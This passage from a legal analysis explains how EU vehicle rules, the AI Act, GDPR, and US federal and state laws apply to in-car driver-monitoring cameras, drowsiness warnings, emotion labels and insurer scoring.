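The American libertarian magazine Reason wrote in September 2026 that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the closed-loop rule, and Carscoops reports privacy advocates' warning that regulators have set up no independent audits. Carscoops also relays a report that Volvo's driver monitoring processes data on external cloud servers. This report is third-hand, from the Belgian broadcaster VRT via a newsletter, and it doesn't make clear which functions use the servers. If the mandatory warning depended on a remote server, it would be hard to call the system a closed loop.

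The limits apply to the warning system, not to the camera itself. A carmaker may add further distraction warnings, such as one for a driver who is lost in thought, and the same limits would apply because these warnings are part of the same system. But a feature that takes group photos, recognises the driver to adjust the seat or labels moods is a separate function, even if it uses the same lens, and the closed loop, as the rules are worded, does not cover it. Carmakers can therefore use a camera they installed to meet a safety law for other purposes, which only general privacy and AI law restrict.

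The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, covering repeated short glances, cognitive distraction and body movements. To meet them, software will have to infer more about the driver, which makes a proper test of data retention more important. The Commission could add such a test at the same time.

### Anger and fatigue under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on companies that supply or use systems it classes as high-risk. It defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

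The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interprets "emotions" broadly, including frustration and boredom, and a supplier can't escape the law by calling anger an "angry attitude". The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The draft gives the example of an in-car system that tracks the driver's face, eyes and posture to detect drowsiness or a sudden health problem, then alerts the driver or stops the car. Such a system falls outside the definition.

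The definition of emotion recognition also excludes detecting a smile, unless the system uses the smile to infer a feeling. BMW's group-photo feature therefore isn't emotion recognition, but it would be if it logged the smiles it detects as happiness.

Stress is harder to classify. McStay and Urquhart group it with fatigue, but a supplier might advertise it as a mood, and the draft's examples of emotions don't include it. The word "intentions" might also cover software that predicts from a driver's eyes that they are about to change lanes. The draft is not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

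Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies only if all its conditions are met, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. According to the law firm Freshfields, a workplace is any setting where someone performs work, so a lorry cab should count. Fatigue warnings for professional drivers remain lawful without the safety exception because they are not emotion recognition, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes.

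A fleet owner who wanted to detect drivers' anger would need the safety exception, and could argue that angry drivers crash more. Under the Commission's guidance from February 2025, the exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The owner's argument would be strongest for an alert that only the driver received. If the anger label also went into a personnel file or to an insurer, the owner could hardly claim that its purpose was safety. The evidence that such labels match drivers' feelings is weak, which would also count against the argument. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

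The ban applies only in work and education. For example, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists a call centre tracking its customers' emotions as a use the ban does not cover. A private car may therefore label its driver as angry, but the Act lists systems that do this as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, test accuracy and document the results.

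Businesses that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendments that summer did not postpone it. People who use a system privately are exempt, so the duty applies more clearly to a taxi firm that analyses its passengers' faces than to a family using its own car.

### How vehicle law limits the AI Act

A drowsiness warning may be high-risk for a different reason, because the Act covers not only a list of uses but also AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A drowsiness warning clearly has that purpose. Even a comfort feature can qualify if its failure would be dangerous. The European Commission's *Draft Commission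 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a lane-assistance system that might steer into something.

This classification has little direct effect in cars. The Act puts vehicle type-approval law in a group called Section B, and only a few of its articles apply to high-risk safety components of Section B products, as the amendment text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission must take the Act's requirements on training data and accuracy into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but carmakers do not have to follow them directly for these components. The articles that impose the Commission's duty have applied since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The distraction rules planned for 2027 are an early opportunity to use these articles,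 for instance by requiring test data on drivers with unusual faces.

Emotion recognition in a car is less clearly exempt. The Section B exception covers systems that are high-risk as safety components, while emotion recognition is high-risk because of its use. A feature that matches the music to the driver's mood has no safety purpose, so its supplier could not rely on the exception. The supplier of an anger detector marketed as preventing road rage could argue that the detector is a safety component and that only vehicle law applies. For Section A products, the amended Act specifies which assessment to follow when a system is high-risk on both grounds. It has no equivalent provision for Section B, so a court may have to decide.

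The amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements for emotion recognition and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For safety components the new date is 2 August 2028, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties that date to Section A, which does not include cars. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A carmaker that introduces a mood feature in 2026 could sell it for years without meeting the requirements.

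### What the Act leaves for motor insurance

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Commission's draft guidelines state that this does not include car insurance. However, they treat accident insurance as a form of health insurance, so an algorithm that prices a driver's personal injury policy might count as high-risk.

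An insurer can therefore use AI to set premiums from braking data without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. If the insurer's score depends on an emotion label, the software that produces the label is still high-risk, but the pricing model is not. A false drowsiness alert that raises Ruth's premium, her most expensive problem, falls outside the Act's high-risk categories for both emotion and insurance.

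The new Article 4a could help find such errors by letting companies process sensitive data, including health data, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also covers systems that are not high-risk, such as a motor insurer's pricing model, if the bias could lead to unlawful discrimination. An insurer could use it to check whether customers it knows to have facial palsy pay too much relative to their claims. But the article doesn't require anyone to check for bias, and it forbids sharing the sensitive data with other parties. Insurers that wanted to pool their records to study a rare condition would need another legal basis, such as the drivers' explicit consent.

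### What the GDPR adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the steps that the other two laws do not. It applies to any data about an identifiable person, which usually includes an alert stored with a vehicle identification number. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the data, must keep the data accurate, and cannot freely reuse data collected for safety to set prices.

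The GDPR applies stricter rules to health data, and to biometric data only if the company uses it to identify someone. Measuring Ruth's eyelids doesn't identify her, but recognising her so that the car can load her seat settings does. Under the AI Act, by contrast, software that reads anger from a face uses biometric data even if it doesn't identify the person.

Ruth's alerts might still be health data, because a long record of them could suggest a sleep disorder. The EU's Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive because of what others can infer from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. So a company that wrongly marked Ruth as having a sleep disorder could not avoid the stricter rules by pointing out that she is healthy.

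An insurer can normally use health data only with the customer's explicit consent or under a specific law that permits it. The customer must be free to refuse, so consent hidden in the terms of a car purchase would not count.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing to insure someone would probably qualify. A 35% higher premium might also qualify, but the courts have not settled how large the difference must be. An insurer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for the contract, but it must let the customer speak to a human, give their view and contest the result. Contractual necessity alone does not permit an automated decision that uses health data.

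A company that only calculates the score may be responsible too. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a telematics firm that sends an insurer Ruth's score of 66. If Ruth lived in Lyon, she could ask for her data, demand that the company correct it and, under a 2025 ruling, get an intelligible explanation of how the company reached the result. The American reporting rules would give her less, since they let a company withhold the score.

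In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. After the AI Act amendments took effect, White & Case reported that the EU institutions were still negotiating the GDPR changes.

### The American mandate for impaired drivers

The US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires new passenger vehicles to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The technology must monitor how the person drives, passively detect whether their blood alcohol is too high, or both. The law doesn't require a camera, so a sensor that measured alcohol in the air around the driver could in principle satisfy it without collecting data about their face.

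The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, missed its November 2024 deadline to write the detailed rules because no passive alcohol test was ready for production. According to Reason, it now aims to finish in 2027. Carscoops describes the United States as moving towards a mandatory rollout of driver monitoring by that year, but carmakers would get more time to comply after the rules were final.

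Mistakes would have worse consequences for drivers than they do under the EU rules, which require only a warning. If a system wrongly refused one journey in 10,000, someone who makes four journeys a day would be stranded about once every seven years. If it misread a particular driver and refused one journey in 100, this would happen about every 25 days. Reason expects that drivers won't be allowed to switch the system off. But the case for accepting some errors is also stronger than it is for a distraction chime, because drunk drivers kill thousands of Americans a year and many would ignore a warning.

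In June 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on a proposed experiment to develop and test a prototype driver monitoring system. The prototype would combine gaze, heart rate variability, lane position and the time before a possible collision. Using several signals could protect a driver who steers normally but whose eyes the camera misreads. It could also add errors, because heart conditions and some medicines change heart rate variability. The notice proposes only a study and does not impose any requirements on carmakers.

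The 2021 mandate also has no rules on who may keep or buy the data. Unless NHTSA or Congress adds some, American drivers could get compulsory monitoring without a closed-loop rule like the EU's.

### Illinois and California

Companies fear the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 more than any other American biometric law, because individuals can sue under it. The act requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's "face geometry", and forbids it to sell the scan. Each person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so a company that scanned 200 drivers without consent would risk between $200,000 and $1 million in damages.

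Drivers sued Lytx, a Californian company that sells dashcams to fleets, under this law. They alleged that its software scanned their faces without their written consent to detect distracted driving. Lytx agreed to settle for $4.25 million without admitting liability.

The settlement left open the main legal question, whether the Illinois law covers monitoring software that measures a face without identifying the person. A federal appeals court in California held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that a face scan is covered only if it can identify someone, but that decision doesn't bind the Illinois courts. A supplier that analyses faces entirely inside the car has another defence. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed claims over face and fingerprint data that stayed on users' own phones, because Apple did not control the data. The Illinois law also exempts insurers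 and other financial institutions covered by the main federal financial privacy law, so Ruth could more easily sue the dashcam company than the insurer that used its data.

California's SB 296, passed in 2023, specifically regulates cameras inside new cars. The manufacturer must prominently disclose the camera, and nobody may sell its images or video to third parties or use them for advertising. Sharing the recordings or storing them outside the car generally requires the user's consent. Drivers depend on public prosecutors to enforce the law.

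The law's weakness is that it protects only images and video. A carmaker could argue that the law doesn't require consent to upload and sell a message such as "drowsy, 14:32". California's general privacy law would still apply, as it did to General Motors.

### One product under all these laws

Suppose a carmaker sells a camera system that warns drivers of fatigue, labels their anger, and combines both results into a score for a motor insurer.

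| Law | Fatigue warning | Anger label | Score sent to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle rules | Require the warning and limit its data | Probably do not apply to a separate feature | Forbid sharing data from the mandatory warning |
| EU AI Act | Applies mainly through vehicle law | Banned at work unless for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk from December 2027 | Motor pricing is not high-risk |
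| GDPR | Applies if the data is personal | Applies, with stricter rules if the label reveals illness | Applies, including limits on automated decisions |
| US 2021 mandate | May require detection of impairment in future | Does not mention emotion | Has no rule |
| Illinois biometric law | May require written consent for the face scan | May require written consent for the face scan | Restricts sharing the scan, but exempts insurers |
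| California SB 296 | Requires disclosure of the camera and restricts its images | Restricts the images, not clearly the label | Does not clearly cover a score without images |

In the EU, the carmaker could not lawfully build the score from the mandatory fatigue warnings. It might try to run a second drowsiness program on the same camera, outside the closed loop, and ask drivers to consent to sharing the results. Regulators would have good reason to see that as a way around the law, especially if both programs gave the same alerts. The carmaker could use the anger label in a private driver's score only if the processing met the GDPR's conditions. A fleet that used the label to score employees would probably break the workplace ban.

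In the United States, a driver's legal protection depends heavily on the state. An Illinois driver might have a claim over the face scan, and California law would stop the insurer from using the score to set rates. In a state with neither protection, no camera law would prevent the transfer of the score to the insurer, and the driver would have to rely on laws on deception, credit reporting and insurance rates.
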